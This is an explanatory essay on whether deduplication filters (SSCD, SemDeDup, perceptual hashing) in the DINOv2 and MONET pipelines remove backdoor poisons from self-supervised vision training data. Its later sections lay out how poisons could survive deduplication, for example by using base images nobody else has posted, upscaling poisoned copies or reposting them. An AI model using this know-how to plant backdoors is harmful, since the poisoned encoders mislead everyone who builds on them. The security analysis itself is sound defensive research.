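# Does image deduplication remove backdoor poisons from web-scale vision datasets?

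## Poisoned images and the removal of duplicates

Developers train their largest computer-vision models on images scraped from the web, often hundreds of millions of them. Anyone can post an image online, so an attacker can add images to the training data that plant a hidden behavior, or backdoor, in the model. Developers routinely delete duplicate images before training, and this might also remove the attacker's images, which tend to resemble one another. Whether it does depends on what kind of resemblance the attack needs and what kind the deduplication method detects.

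### Encoders, and learning from crops

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that later programs use in place of the image. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) presents a family of encoders that Meta trained on 142 million images; the largest turns each image into 1,536 numbers. Someone who wants to sort dog photographs by breed can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its vectors, which needs only a modest number of labeled photographs. One encoder can therefore be used in many applications whose builders have never looked at its training images.

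Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on images without labels. In the branch that includes DINOv2, the training program cuts random crops out of each photograph, shifts their colors or blurs them, and adjusts the encoder so that crops of the same photograph get similar vectors. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) traces the refinements that led to DINOv2, including the use of two large crops and several small ones, so that the vector for a dog's ear has to match the vector for most of the dog. The encoder could make the vectors match by giving every image the same one, so each method adds a way to prevent this, commonly by pushing the vectors for crops of different photographs apart. After training on enough images, the encoder gives similar vectors to photographs with similar content.

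### One dog breed and one patch

A poison is an image that an attacker adds to the training data to change what the model learns. Here the attacker wants to create a backdoor, which means that a particular pattern, called the trigger, makes the model assign an input to a category the attacker chose. The attacker pastes the trigger onto a photograph called the base image.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, poisoned ImageNet-100, a collection of 100 categories with about 1,300 photographs each. For one of their targets, the Rottweiler, they pasted a trigger, a 50-pixel square of blurry colors, at random places on half of the Rottweiler photographs. This made about 650 poisons, or 0.5% of the collection. They then trained encoders by several self-supervised methods and used a small set of clean labeled images to train a simple classifier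 on top of each.

With MoCo v2, which pushes the representations of crops from different photographs apart, the classifier got 49.9% of ordinary test images right whether or not the encoder had learned from poisons, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack. When the researchers pasted the square onto the test images, the classifier misclassified 25 images of other categories as Rottweilers with the clean encoder and 458 with the poisoned one. With BYOL, which does not push representations apart in this way, the count rose from 32 to 966.

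ImageNet-100 has 50 test images per category, so 4,950 of them show something other than a Rottweiler. The two counts are about 9% and 20% of that total, so at this dose the square makes the classifier label only a minority of the images as Rottweilers. A heavier dose has a much larger effect. In an early version of the paper, Saha and colleagues poisoned all of the Rottweiler photographs and trained the classifier on the full set of labels. The counts reached 3,441 for MoCo v2 and 4,588 for BYOL, and the BYOL count is more than 90% of the 4,950 images.

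Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the attack works because the network easily detects the square, which always looks the same, and learns it as part of the surroundings in which Rottweilers appear. They first proposed that one random crop of a poisoned image may contain the square while another contains only the dog, and that the network learns to treat the square like a dog because training makes the two crops' vectors similar. They dropped this explanation after a test in which the square could appear in only one of the two crops. The classifier then wrongly assigned an average of 52 patched images to the target category, compared with 461 when the square could appear in both crops and 23 with a clean encoder.

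### Why the poisons have to share something

When a training set has labels, an attacker can paste a patch on photographs of anything and label them all "Rottweiler", and the model learns to connect the patch with the label. Without labels, a model can learn to connect the patch with Rottweilers only if the two appear together in many images. Saha and colleagues found that the attack weakened as they reduced the number of poisoned images. When these made up 0.05% of the collection, or about 65 images, the poisoned encoder behaved almost like a clean one.

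Repeating the trigger is not enough either. An effective set of poisons also repeats the kind of thing the trigger appears with. When the same researchers pasted a trigger on 5% of the collection, about 6,500 images from random categories, accuracy on patched test images fell by only five points, from 46.6% to 41.7%. They attributed the mild damage to the patch having no single category to become associated with.

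An attacker can supply that second ingredient with real photographs of the target category, as in the Rottweiler case, but has to collect hundreds of them. The attack in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) needs as few as three. The attacker cuts the animal or thing, called the reference object, out of each photograph. A program then pastes a randomly chosen reference object and the trigger onto an unrelated background photograph, the base image, and repeats this with other backgrounds until there are enough poisons. Cutting out the object is meant to keep the network from connecting the trigger with the original photograph's background.

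Zhang and colleagues place the two pieces so that one random crop is likely to catch the object and another the trigger. A similar mechanism failed to explain the Rottweiler attack, but the results need not conflict, because in that earlier test the crop with the square would often have shown the dog as well. With three photographs and poisons at 0.5% of the collection, they report success rates above 90%. That is again about 650 poisons in a collection the size of ImageNet-100, so each of the three cut-outs would recur roughly 200 times.

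### Why builders of image collections delete duplicates

Images on the web are often repeated. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) measured this repetition in 440 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. The paper used an existing encoder to turn each image into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Half of the images had a similarity of 0.97 or higher with at least one other image. One group contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another contained about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

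Training on such copies uses computing time and teaches the model little. When Abbas and colleagues deleted 37% of the collection, accuracy on their main test did not fall. Deleting half lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and halved the training time. The comparison took under 1% of the computing used for training, so the step is easy to adopt. Builders of video models also remove duplicates. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's account of its models, reports removing about 30% of the training videos, for balance and efficiency and to lower the chance that the model memorizes particular samples.

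Memorization is a separate reason to deduplicate, especially for models that generate images, because a model may later reproduce a picture that recurs many times in training. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open collection of 103.8 million images for such models, lists diversity, memorization and overfitting as reasons for deduplication.

Training images can also overlap with test sets. A model trained on a benchmark's test images, or on slightly cropped versions of them, gets an inflated score. Oquab and colleagues therefore remove near-duplicates of the test and validation images of every benchmark they use, as well as duplicates within their web images.

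"Duplicate" can mean three things, and the distinction matters for poisons. Exact duplicates are files with identical bits, which a program can find by comparing short fingerprints of the files. Near-duplicates are edited copies of the same source image, such as cropped or recompressed versions or ones overlaid with text. Semantic duplicates are different source images that show much the same thing, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks.

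Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) divide the scale more finely in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, a benchmark for finding edited copies. From most to least similar, they distinguish copies whose changes a person can barely notice, more heavily edited copies, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same category. Abbas and colleagues use the terms differently. Their "semantic duplicates" include edited copies of one image, and they call the two retrievers "semantically redundant".

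It is also unclear exactly which images count as duplicates. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of what image networks memorize, lists photographs of the same painting and consecutive frames of a video as unclear cases. Duplicates can also be defined by their effect on training. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as language models become more capable, texts with the same meaning in different words increasingly push training in the same direction, and so act more like duplicates, even though no copy detector would pair them.

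A dataset builder has to choose how similar two images must be before one is deleted. Aubin and colleagues remove exact and near-duplicates but deliberately keep semantic ones, such as different pictures from the same series, for variety. Abbas and colleagues can loosen their threshold to remove some semantically redundant pictures as well. The first policy might keep two Rottweiler photographs with the same square on them, while the second might treat them as duplicates.

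### A tidying step as a security filter

None of these reasons for deduplication concerns attackers. Abbas and colleagues state that their method does not address "misleading data", meaning examples that make a model worse. A deduplication filter may still remove poisons by accident, which would be useful because inspecting a billion images by hand is impractical. No published experiment appears to have run poisons that target self-supervised learning through DINOv2's deduplication step, so any conclusion has to combine evidence about the filter with evidence about the attacks.

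DINOv2 and MONET both filter out near-duplicates with Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), whose network gives edited copies of an image similar vectors. Douze and colleagues point out that copy detection is closely related to self-supervised training, since an encoder that learns to match crops of one photograph is in effect learning to recognize copies. But the two serve different purposes. The attack succeeds if the encoder picks up one small detail that recurs across many images, while the filter deletes an image only if the whole image scores as a copy of another.

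The shared trigger is the weaker of the two resemblances among poisons. Two Rottweiler poisons show different dogs in different places, with the same small square on each. Without the square they would be semantic duplicates at most. The filter would link them only if the square weighed heavily in the comparison, which seems unlikely, though copy detectors do mistakenly match different images that share some content. Aubin and colleagues found that two bar charts with unrelated data scored 0.92 because they came from one template, and two quotation cards with the same portrait but different words scored 0.91, both well above the cut-off of 0.75. Unlike a pasted square, the shared material in those pairs made up much of the picture.

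Poisons that share a reference object have more in common, because each contains a literal copy of the same cut-out. Douze and colleagues describe the basic task of copy detection as deciding whether part of one image comes from another. By that description these poisons are copies of each other. Strictly, so are two photographs with the same square, but the copied part is tiny. Aubin and colleagues also show SSCD matching pictures with different backgrounds, which is roughly the situation when one cut-out is placed on two backgrounds. How well that comparison holds probably depends on how much of the frame the object fills.

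A poisoned image can also be a near-duplicate of a clean one. If the attacker pastes a small square onto a photograph from the web, and the developers' program collected the original too, the filter should link the two and delete one. This link does not require the poisons to resemble each other, so 650 poisons made from 650 different photographs would form 650 separate pairs. However, the deletion may not help the defender. MONET's pipeline keeps the version with the higher resolution and breaks ties with a score for visual appeal, and neither criterion identifies the clean version. An attacker can avoid the pairing altogether by starting from photographs that never appeared online.

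## How a copy-detection pipeline decides which images to delete

The DINOv2 and MONET pipelines both delete images in two steps. SSCD turns each image into a vector, and a program then finds groups of vectors that lie close together and removes all but one image from each group. Whether a poisoned image is deleted therefore depends on which images SSCD has learned to place close together and on how close the developers require two vectors to be to count as copies.

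### What counts as a copy

Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues designed SSCD for content moderation (*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, 2022). After a moderator on a photo-sharing platform judges a harmful picture, thousands of users may upload it again. SSCD lets the platform recognize those uploads even when someone has cropped the picture, written over it or taken a screenshot of it.

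Under their definition, two images are copies if and only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image. If two tourists photograph a statue from the same spot, their photographs are not copies, however alike they look, because each is its own source image. The definition doesn't specify how much of the source has to remain. Pizzi and colleagues call a collage with a small piece of a photograph in one corner a partial copy of that photograph, and they train the network to recognize some partial copies.

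SSCD was designed as the first of two stages. A moderation system uses its vectors to shortlist possible matches, and a slower program then compares the local details of each pair, so a false match wastes only some computing time. The DINOv2 and MONET papers describe deduplication without that second stage, so in those pipelines a false match deletes an image that isn't a copy.

### Learning to ignore edits

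SSCD's training builds on SimCLR, a self-supervised method. The program takes a batch of 4,096 images and makes two edited versions of each, 8,192 in all. Training then adjusts the network so that the vector of each version is similar to its partner's and different from the other 8,190. For a version *i* with partner *j*, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)) ]

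Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors divided by 0.05, and the sum runs over every version *k* in the batch other than *i*. The loss is small when the partner's term makes up most of the sum. Dividing by 0.05 exaggerates differences, so an image whose cosine similarity is 0.1 lower than the partner's contributes about a seventh as much to the sum. Training therefore concentrates on the unrelated images that look most like version *i*.

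The choice of edits determines what the network learns to ignore. The fullest version of SSCD uses these:

| Edit | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip, random crop, color changes, grayscale, mild blur | SimCLR's usual settings |
| Strong blur | 50% |
| Emoji of random size | 20% |
| JPEG compression | 20% |
| Overlaid text with random font, size, color and opacity | 10% |
| Rotation, half of the time by a multiple of 90 degrees | 10% |
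| Mixup: average the pixels of two images | 2.5% |
| CutMix: move a rectangle from one image into another | 2.5% |

An emoji pasted onto a photograph is much like a trigger pasted onto a base image. If the program samples the edits for each version independently, 32% of training pairs have an emoji on only one version. Training pushes the network to give both versions nearly the same vector, so SSCD should be good at matching a patched photograph to its original.

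CutMix is the part of the training most like a poison with a pasted object. A mixed image counts as a match for both of its sources, and Pizzi and colleagues changed the loss so that it does not penalize the network for placing the image near either one. But CutMix is rare, and the pieces are usually large. Pizzi and colleagues chose the distribution of each source's share to avoid mixtures taken almost entirely from one image, so the smaller source supplies less than a tenth of the picture in only about 6% of mixtures. Roughly one training image in 700 contains a rectangle that small from another photograph.

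### Keeping everything else apart

Pizzi and colleagues found that SimCLR's 512-dimensional image vectors in effect use only about 256 dimensions, which leaves unrelated images closer together than they need to be. They therefore added a second term, entropy regularization, to the loss. For each image, it adds the negative logarithm of the distance to the nearest vector in the batch that comes from a different source.

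The logarithm makes the term push unrelated images apart strongly when they are close and weakly when they are far apart. Moving two unrelated images from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the term by 0.69, while moving them from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers it by less than 0.1. SSCD gives this term a weight of 30. At weights above 40, training becomes unstable and can produce vectors that are evenly spread but useless, because copies of the same image are no longer close together.

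In a preliminary experiment, raising the weight made the network better at finding copies and worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. The researchers attribute this to the different needs of the two tasks. A classifier benefits when all Rottweilers lie in one dense region, while an ideal copy descriptor keeps photographs of two different Rottweilers as far apart as a Rottweiler and a teapot. The encoder that an attacker wants to poison has to group images by content, which SSCD's training works against.

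### One vector for the whole picture

The pipeline resizes each image so that its shorter side is 288 pixels, then passes it through a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The network's last layer produces a grid in which each position describes one region of the image. A pooling step then reduces the grid to a single list of numbers that describes the whole image.

Many classifiers average each feature over all positions. SSCD instead uses generalized-mean pooling (GeM), which cubes the values, averages the cubes and takes the cube root. If a feature has the value 10 at one of 100 positions and 0 elsewhere, the plain average is 0.1, the GeM value is about 2.2 and the maximum is 10. A striking detail in a small region therefore affects the result much more than its share of the area would suggest, but much less than if it filled the frame.

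Another layer reduces the result to 512 numbers. The program then applies whitening, a transformation that evens out how much the vectors vary in each direction, and scales every vector to length 1. The resulting 512 numbers are the copy descriptor.

Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD has trouble with collages in which the copied content fills only a small region, because one descriptor has to represent the whole image. This weakness would cause the filter to miss related poisons. They suggest that such cases may need methods that compare local details. They also say that SSCD is imprecise on text-only images, because it largely ignores text, and that it may identify different photographs of one scene, such as a landmark, as copies. These errors would cause the filter to link images that have no common source.

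### How often it is right

Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on DISC2021, a benchmark by Douze and colleagues with a million reference images and 50,000 queries. Of the queries, 10,000 are edited copies of a reference image and the rest are distractors. The score is micro average precision, or µAP. Kim, Woo and Nang (2024) explain in *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* that the evaluator merges the proposed matches for all queries into one list and sorts it by similarity. Precision is the share of true copies among the pairs down to a given point in the list, and µAP averages it over the points at which a true copy appears. If a list has two true copies, in first and third place, the score is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 83 out of 100. A distractor that ranks high lowers the precision at every true copy below it, whichever query that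 copy belongs to, much as it would lower precision in a pipeline with one fixed threshold.

SSCD scored 61.5 when trained on DISC images with the full set of edits. SimCLR scored 13.1, and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 32.2. SSCD's score rises to 72.5 when the evaluator also subtracts each query's average similarity to a background collection, but DINOv2's appendix defines similarity as the plain cosine, so 61.5 is the more relevant figure. In a comparison of models trained on ImageNet with fewer edits, the entropy term alone raised the score from 33.0 to 50.4.

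Many of the DISC edits are severe. A version of SSCD trained on ImageNet ranked the correct source first for 78% of the copies, so it missed about one in five even before thresholding. On Copydays, a small older benchmark padded with 10,000 unrelated photographs, SSCD scored 98.1.

Look-alikes are harder for copy detectors. Kim and colleagues report results on NDEC, a benchmark in which almost half the queries are photographs that resemble a reference image but are not copies of it. SSCD scored 42.4 µAP on it, though the absolute level is a little uncertain because the paper's text gives the background-adjusted scores at half the values in its table. *Towards Image Copy Detection at E-commerce Scale*, a paper from Amazon, reports that whole-image descriptors struggle to separate near-duplicates from semantically similar pictures. Its solution includes a second stage that compares local features,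 which the dataset pipelines leave out.

### From matches to components

Oquab and colleagues first remove the simplest repeats from their web images by comparing short hashes. This leaves 1.2 billion images according to the main text, or 1.3 billion according to the appendix. Comparing every pair among 1.3 billion images would take about 8 × 10^17 comparisons, so for each image the copy-detection program retrieves only the 64 with the most similar SSCD descriptors. It counts those with a similarity above 0.6 as matches.

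The program then sorts the images into groups called components. It starts with each image in its own group and merges the two groups that each match connects. At the end, any two images joined by a chain of matches are in the same component. The program keeps one representative of each component and deletes the rest, which reduced the pool from 1.3 to 1.1 billion images (about 15%). Oquab and colleagues do not say how the program picks the representative. When a component contains both a poison and its clean original, that choice determines which of the two, if either, is kept.

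Each merge removes one more image from the dataset, so a false match removes one extra image whether it joins two large components or two single photographs.

The limit of 64 neighbors can leave extra copies behind. Abbas and colleagues found 307,000 European Union flags in LAION. Even if all of them were similar enough to match, each would link to only 64 others, so as few as 65 flags could form a separate component. In the worst case, about 4,700 flags would remain. The neighbor lists probably overlap enough to join most of these groups, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. The search also runs on compressed vectors, so it is approximate and can miss a neighbor.

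### Four images, four thresholds

Suppose B is a photograph of a street, A is a crop of its left half, and C is a crop of its right half. D is a second photograph taken from the same spot a minute later. The similarities, invented for this example, are 0.72 for A and B, 0.68 for B and C, 0.50 for B and D, and 0.35 or less for all other pairs.

| Threshold | Matches | Components | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
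| 0.75 | none | A; B; C; D | 4 |
| 0.70 | A–B | A, B; C; D | 3 |
| 0.60 | A–B, B–C | A, B, C; D | 2 |
| 0.45 | A–B, B–C, B–D | A, B, C, D | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.60, A matches B and B matches C, so all three fall into one component, even though A and C do not match and show different halves of the street. If the program keeps only A, it deletes the component's images of the right half of the street.

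If the program instead went through the images in order and deleted each one that matched an image it had already kept, it would keep A, delete B and then keep C, because C matches B but not A. With components, the order does not affect how many images are kept. A set of poisons can be reduced to a single image even if most pairs in it do not match, as long as enough pairs match to link the whole set.

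### The second pass, against benchmark images

Oquab and colleagues then apply a similar procedure to remove web images that overlap with their benchmarks. They call its threshold of 0.45 stricter because a lower threshold counts more pairs as matches, so 0.45 deletes more images than 0.6 would.

The deletion rule also changes. The program finds the component containing each benchmark image and deletes all the web images in it, without keeping a representative. If D in the example were a benchmark photograph, the program would delete A, B and C, even though A's similarity to D is well below 0.45. A single false match can therefore remove every web image in a component.

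This pass reduced the pool from 1.1 billion to 744 million images, a cut of about a third and many more images than the first pass removed. Copies of benchmark photographs can hardly make up a third of a web crawl, so many of the deleted images were presumably look-alikes, or images that a chain of matches connected to one. Oquab and colleagues do not report the sizes of the components.

Their paper is inconsistent about which images the program compares the web images with. The main text lists the benchmarks' test and validation sets, but the appendix lists their training and test sets. The difference would matter for the Rottweiler attack, in which Saha and colleagues pasted their square onto ImageNet training photographs. If an attacker posted those poisons online and the appendix is right, the second pass should match most of them to their source photographs and delete all those it matches.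 If the main text is right, the program would compare them only with test and validation photographs, which show other dogs.

Oquab and colleagues then use a separate encoder to select the web images that resemble those in their hand-picked datasets, which keeps at most about a sixth of the remaining 744 million. To reach training, a poison therefore has to differ from other images according to SSCD and then resemble a hand-picked dataset according to the second encoder.

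### MONET's two filters

Aubin and colleagues do most of their deduplication with a simpler tool, a perceptual hash, which they compute after removing images with the same web address. The program converts an image to grayscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into patterns that vary slowly or quickly across the picture. It keeps the 64 slowest patterns and records whether the strength of each is above or below the median. These 64 bits change little when someone recompresses or resizes an image or adds a small overlay, so this step may already pair a photograph with a patched copy.

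The hash removed about 19.7 million images within the individual sources and another 1.94 million across them. It misses flipped or cropped copies because those edits change too many of the bits, and it can falsely match unrelated pictures with similar layouts, whose bits are nearly the same. In one group of false matches, a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug all appeared as small objects on plain backgrounds.

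The pipeline then uses SSCD to find copies the hash missed, again with 64 neighbors per image. It merges pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75 into components and keeps the highest-resolution image in each. This removed 5.22 million images, about 4.5% of those remaining. DINOv2's first pass removed a much larger share, and the threshold is only part of the reason. Aubin and colleagues had already dropped small and unattractive images from their largest sources, and many of those images may have been repeats.

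### What a threshold of 0.75 means

Aubin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, which the developers of SSCD recommend as the point where precision on the DISC benchmark is 90%. This means that nine in ten benchmark pairs scoring at least 0.75 are real copies. Precision does not measure how many real copies score below the threshold and are missed.

Precision measured on one collection also doesn't carry over directly to another. Suppose 100 pairs score above the threshold, 90 of them copies and 10 look-alikes. In a collection with ten times as many look-alikes for each copy, 90 copies and 100 look-alikes would score above it, and precision would drop from 90% to 47%. A web crawl with many product photographs on white backgrounds might have a very different mix from DISC. Aubin and colleagues therefore also inspected random pairs by eye from each 0.05-wide band of scores. Above 0.75, they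 found that almost all pairs were near-duplicates, except for charts and quotation cards made from a shared template. Below 0.75, they found related but distinct pictures. Most images had no neighbor scoring above about 0.5, and these images were distinct.

Judged by that inspection, DINOv2's threshold of 0.6 falls among pictures that are related but not copies, and 0.45 falls among pictures that are barely related. The comparison is only rough, because MONET uses the version of SSCD trained on DISC images with every edit in the table above, while Oquab and colleagues do not name their version, and the same score may mean something different in another version. Still, a looser threshold very likely removes more poisons, because it links images that resemble each other less. It also removes more clean images that merely look alike. The 90% figure does not show how many poisons fall on either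 side of a threshold, since the benchmark contains no sets of poisons.

### Deleting by meaning instead

SemDeDup, the method of Abbas and colleagues, works similarly but uses vectors from an ordinary encoder. To avoid comparing every pair, it sorts the vectors into clusters and looks for close pairs only within each cluster. From each group of duplicates it keeps the image farthest from the cluster's center. It misses near-duplicates that land in different clusters.

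Similarity scores from such an encoder aren't comparable to SSCD's, because an ordinary encoder gives high scores to two photographs of the same kind of thing, while SSCD's entropy term pushes them apart. A semantic filter therefore needs a high threshold to avoid deleting whole categories, and lowering it even slightly can delete many more images.

The two kinds of vector may also respond differently to a shared trigger. Pizzi and colleagues found that SimCLR's mistakes on DISC often paired images with the same kind of distortion, such as slanted text or grain. SSCD more often matched a distorted image to its source. If the encoder behind a semantic filter behaves like SimCLR, it might match two poisoned images of different dogs because they share a trigger square, whereas SSCD would not match them.

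## Poisons that share only a pasted trigger

SSCD could match a Rottweiler poison with another poison or with the clean photograph it was made from, and the two matches would have very different consequences.

### How the attacker makes them

The attacker makes the trigger by smoothly enlarging a four-by-four image of random colors to 50 by 50 pixels, which gives a square of soft colored blotches. Saha and colleagues took ten such squares from an earlier attack on models trained with labels. For each target category, they pasted one square at random places on photographs of that category. The attacker only needs a crawler to collect the images, and does not need access to the training program or knowledge of the network.

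Follow-up papers restrict where the trigger can be randomly placed. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) and *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) both leave a 25% margin on every side, so the square falls in the middle half of the picture. A central square is more likely to appear in both crops of a photograph, which Saha and colleagues found the attack needs. When *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) always pasted a patch in the lower right corner, success on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, fell from 33% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

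The square covers a smaller share of a larger picture. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common training size, it covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or 5.0%. Tejankar and colleagues also give about 5%. The same square covers 1.3% of a 500 by 375 photograph and 0.3% of a 1,000 by 750 one. To cover 5% of the largest photograph, an attacker needs a square about 194 pixels wide.

Other experiments use triggers that cover less of the image. *ESTAS* (2022), which describes a related attack, pastes a 6×6-pixel square on images 32 pixels wide, covering 3.5% of the area. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), a 16×16-pixel square covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel-wide image, and even a 4×4-pixel square worked. But that attack targets models trained on images with captions, and the attacker can write the target category into the caption. Without captions, the square probably has to be easier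 to notice.

The Rottweiler results were relatively weak. Tejankar and colleagues averaged results over ten target categories at the same 0.5% dose and found that the square caused 14% of test images from other categories to be classified as the target with MoCo v2, and 42% with BYOL. With MoCo v3 and a vision transformer, the type of network DINOv2 uses, the average was 34.5%, and it rose to 51% when they doubled the dose. Results also vary widely by category. When Saha and colleagues poisoned every photograph in the target category and trained with MoCo v2, the square produced 409 false positives for ambulance and 4,024 for laptop.

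### Two different dogs with the same square

Saha and colleagues pasted the square on 50 test photographs from ten categories and made two-dimensional plots of their vectors from a poisoned encoder and a clean one. The poisoned encoder placed the 50 images close to the Rottweilers, while the clean encoder spread them almost evenly across the plot. So the square draws images together in a network that has learned from the poisons. SSCD has not learned from them, because its developers trained it beforehand on other images. Tejankar and colleagues use the closeness between images with the square in a defense, but they first have to train an encoder on the poisoned data.

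The plot is rough, covers 50 images and uses a different network, so SSCD's own training is better evidence. About 1,640 of the 8,192 edited images in a training batch carry an emoji. If the program chose among 3,000 emoji, each batch would contain around 450 pairs of different photographs with the same emoji. The loss treats each pair as unrelated, so SSCD is trained directly to separate images that share only a pasted overlay. The entropy term strengthens this separation when such a pair are nearest neighbors. CutMix has the opposite effect, but it is rare.

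A simple model shows how strongly the square would have to affect the descriptor. Suppose the descriptor of a poison is the sum of a part that comes from the photograph and a part that comes from the square, and that the photographs of two poisons have nothing in common. Let *w* be the square's share of the descriptor's squared length. Then

similarity of two poisons = *w*

similarity of a poison and its clean original = √(1 − *w*)

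As the trigger's weight *w* rises, poisons become more similar to each other and less similar to their originals. At DINOv2's threshold of 0.6, two poisons match if *w* is above 0.60, and a poison matches its original if *w* is below 0.64. A trigger with a weight between those values produces both kinds of match, and any other trigger produces only one. At MONET's threshold of 0.75, two poisons match if *w* is above 0.75, and a poison matches its original if *w* is below 0.44, so a trigger with a weight between those values would produce neither.

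SSCD's GeM pooling step gives a rough estimate of *w*. Suppose the square covers a share *f* of the image, the photograph's features have the value 1 wherever it is visible, and the square's features have the value *v* wherever it appears. Pooling then gives (1 − *f*)^(1/3) for the photograph and *v* · *f*^(1/3) for the square, and *w* can be calculated from these two values squared.

| Area covered | Strength *v* of the square's features | Similarity of two poisons | Similarity of poison and original |
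|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 1.3% | 3 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The two poisons match at 0.6 only in the last row, where the poison no longer matches its original. These numbers come from an invented model, not from measurements of SSCD. The real network doesn't cleanly separate the features of the square from those of the photograph. The model also leaves out the effect of training, which suppresses overlays and should make *w* smaller. Still, two poisons made from different photographs in the published attack most likely do not match.

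Several things could change that.

The first is a larger trigger. Tejankar and colleagues tested poisons with five squares each, covering about 25% of the picture. This raised false positives only from 1,709 to 1,997 out of a possible 4,950, so an attacker has no strong reason to accept a greater risk of detection. In the experiments with captions, patches larger than 16 pixels did not succeed significantly more often either.

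Plain backgrounds are a bigger problem for the attacker. In a catalog photograph, the object may fill a tenth of the frame, with white around it. If the white area produces no features, a square covering 5% of the picture with *v* = 1 gets a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.12, and with *v* = 2 it gets 0.72. A set of poisoned product photographs could therefore collapse into one component, while a set of poisoned photographs of dogs in gardens would not.

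Pooling contributes to both effects. With ordinary averaging instead of GeM, the 5% square at *v* = 1 would have a weight of only 0.003. Whitening might also contribute, because it stretches directions in which ordinary images hardly vary, and an unusual pattern of colors could lie in one of them. But Pizzi and colleagues argue that the entropy term spreads the vectors so evenly that whitening distorts them less.

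The photographs may also resemble each other before the attacker alters them. If two clean photographs have a similarity of *s*, the poisons made from them have a similarity of *w* + (1 − *w*)*s*. With a weight of 0.12, the square raises a pair's similarity above 0.6 only if *s* is at least 0.54. MONET's developers found that most images had no neighbor above about 0.5, so few pairs of Rottweilers should be that close, though photographs of the same dog at the same show might be.

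The blur in SSCD's training helps the defender less than it might seem. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that it makes the network less sensitive to fine detail, but the square has hardly any, because each of its 16 colors covers a patch about 12 pixels wide. Much of that pattern would survive the blur. The random color changes and grayscale conversion in training are more likely to make the network insensitive to the square.

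### A poison and the photograph under it

SSCD tolerates overlays, so a poison should match a clean copy of its base image. In the table, similarity with the published square ranges from 0.66 to 0.97, always above DINOv2's threshold, and SSCD's emoji training should push the true value toward the upper end. If the crawl contains the clean photograph, it will very likely land in the same component as the poison.

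Without a stated rule for picking the representative, the simplest assumption is a random choice. If the component contains the poison and *r* clean copies, it has *r* + 1 images, each equally likely to stay, and the poison survives with probability

1 / (*r* + 1)

A poison's chance of surviving is 50% with one clean copy, 20% with four, and 10% with nine. Strictly, *r* counts every other image in the component, including look-alikes connected through a chain of matches. If each of 650 poisons had exactly one clean copy in the crawl, about 325 would survive, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 25 through chance alone.

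Some photographs are reposted far more often than others, so the average number of copies can give a misleading estimate of how many poisons survive. Suppose that 300 of the 650 base images have no clean copy in the crawl, 200 have one, 100 have four and 50 have 49. The average is 4.7 copies, for which the formula predicts 114 survivors. Adding up each image's chance of survival instead gives 300 + 100 + 20 + 1 = 421. Most of these survivors are photographs that nobody else has posted, so an attacker who avoids popular pictures loses few poisons to deduplication.

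Reposting the poison also improves its chance of surviving. If the attacker posts *k* slightly different files of the same patched photograph, the chance that one of them is the representative is *k* / (*k* + *r*), or 90% for nine patched files and one clean copy. Deduplication still keeps at most one file from the component, so the extra files don't add more poisons to the deduplicated dataset.

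MONET's pipeline keeps the file with the highest resolution, so the number of clean copies doesn't matter. For example, a photograph might exist online at widths of 640, 1,024 and 1,600 pixels. If an attacker downloads the middle version, pastes the trigger square and posts the result at the same size, the pipeline will keep the largest clean copy. If the attacker first enlarges the image to 2,000 pixels, the pipeline will keep the poisoned copy, even if there are a hundred smaller clean copies and the enlargement adds no real detail. If the pipeline chose a copy at random instead, the attacker could improve the poison's chances only by choosing rarer photographs or by reposting the poisoned copy.

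### Where the base images come from

The attacker's source of photographs therefore decides more than the trigger does.

The calculation above matters only for photographs scraped from the web, which are the cheapest source. Deduplication can delete a poison made from such a photograph only if the crawler also collected a clean copy. A crawl of 1.3 billion images covers only part of the web, so even a photograph with several copies online may have none in the pool.

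Patched copies of benchmark photographs are more likely to be removed, because DINOv2's second pass keeps no representative, so their survival probability drops from 1 / (*r* + 1) to zero. Whether the pass removes patched ImageNet training photographs depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of it is right. The pass covers only the datasets that Oquab and colleagues use for evaluation, and their list does not mark ImageNet-22k, a larger collection of 14.2 million images, as one of them. Under either description, a patched copy of a photograph that appears only in ImageNet-22k would escape the second pass.

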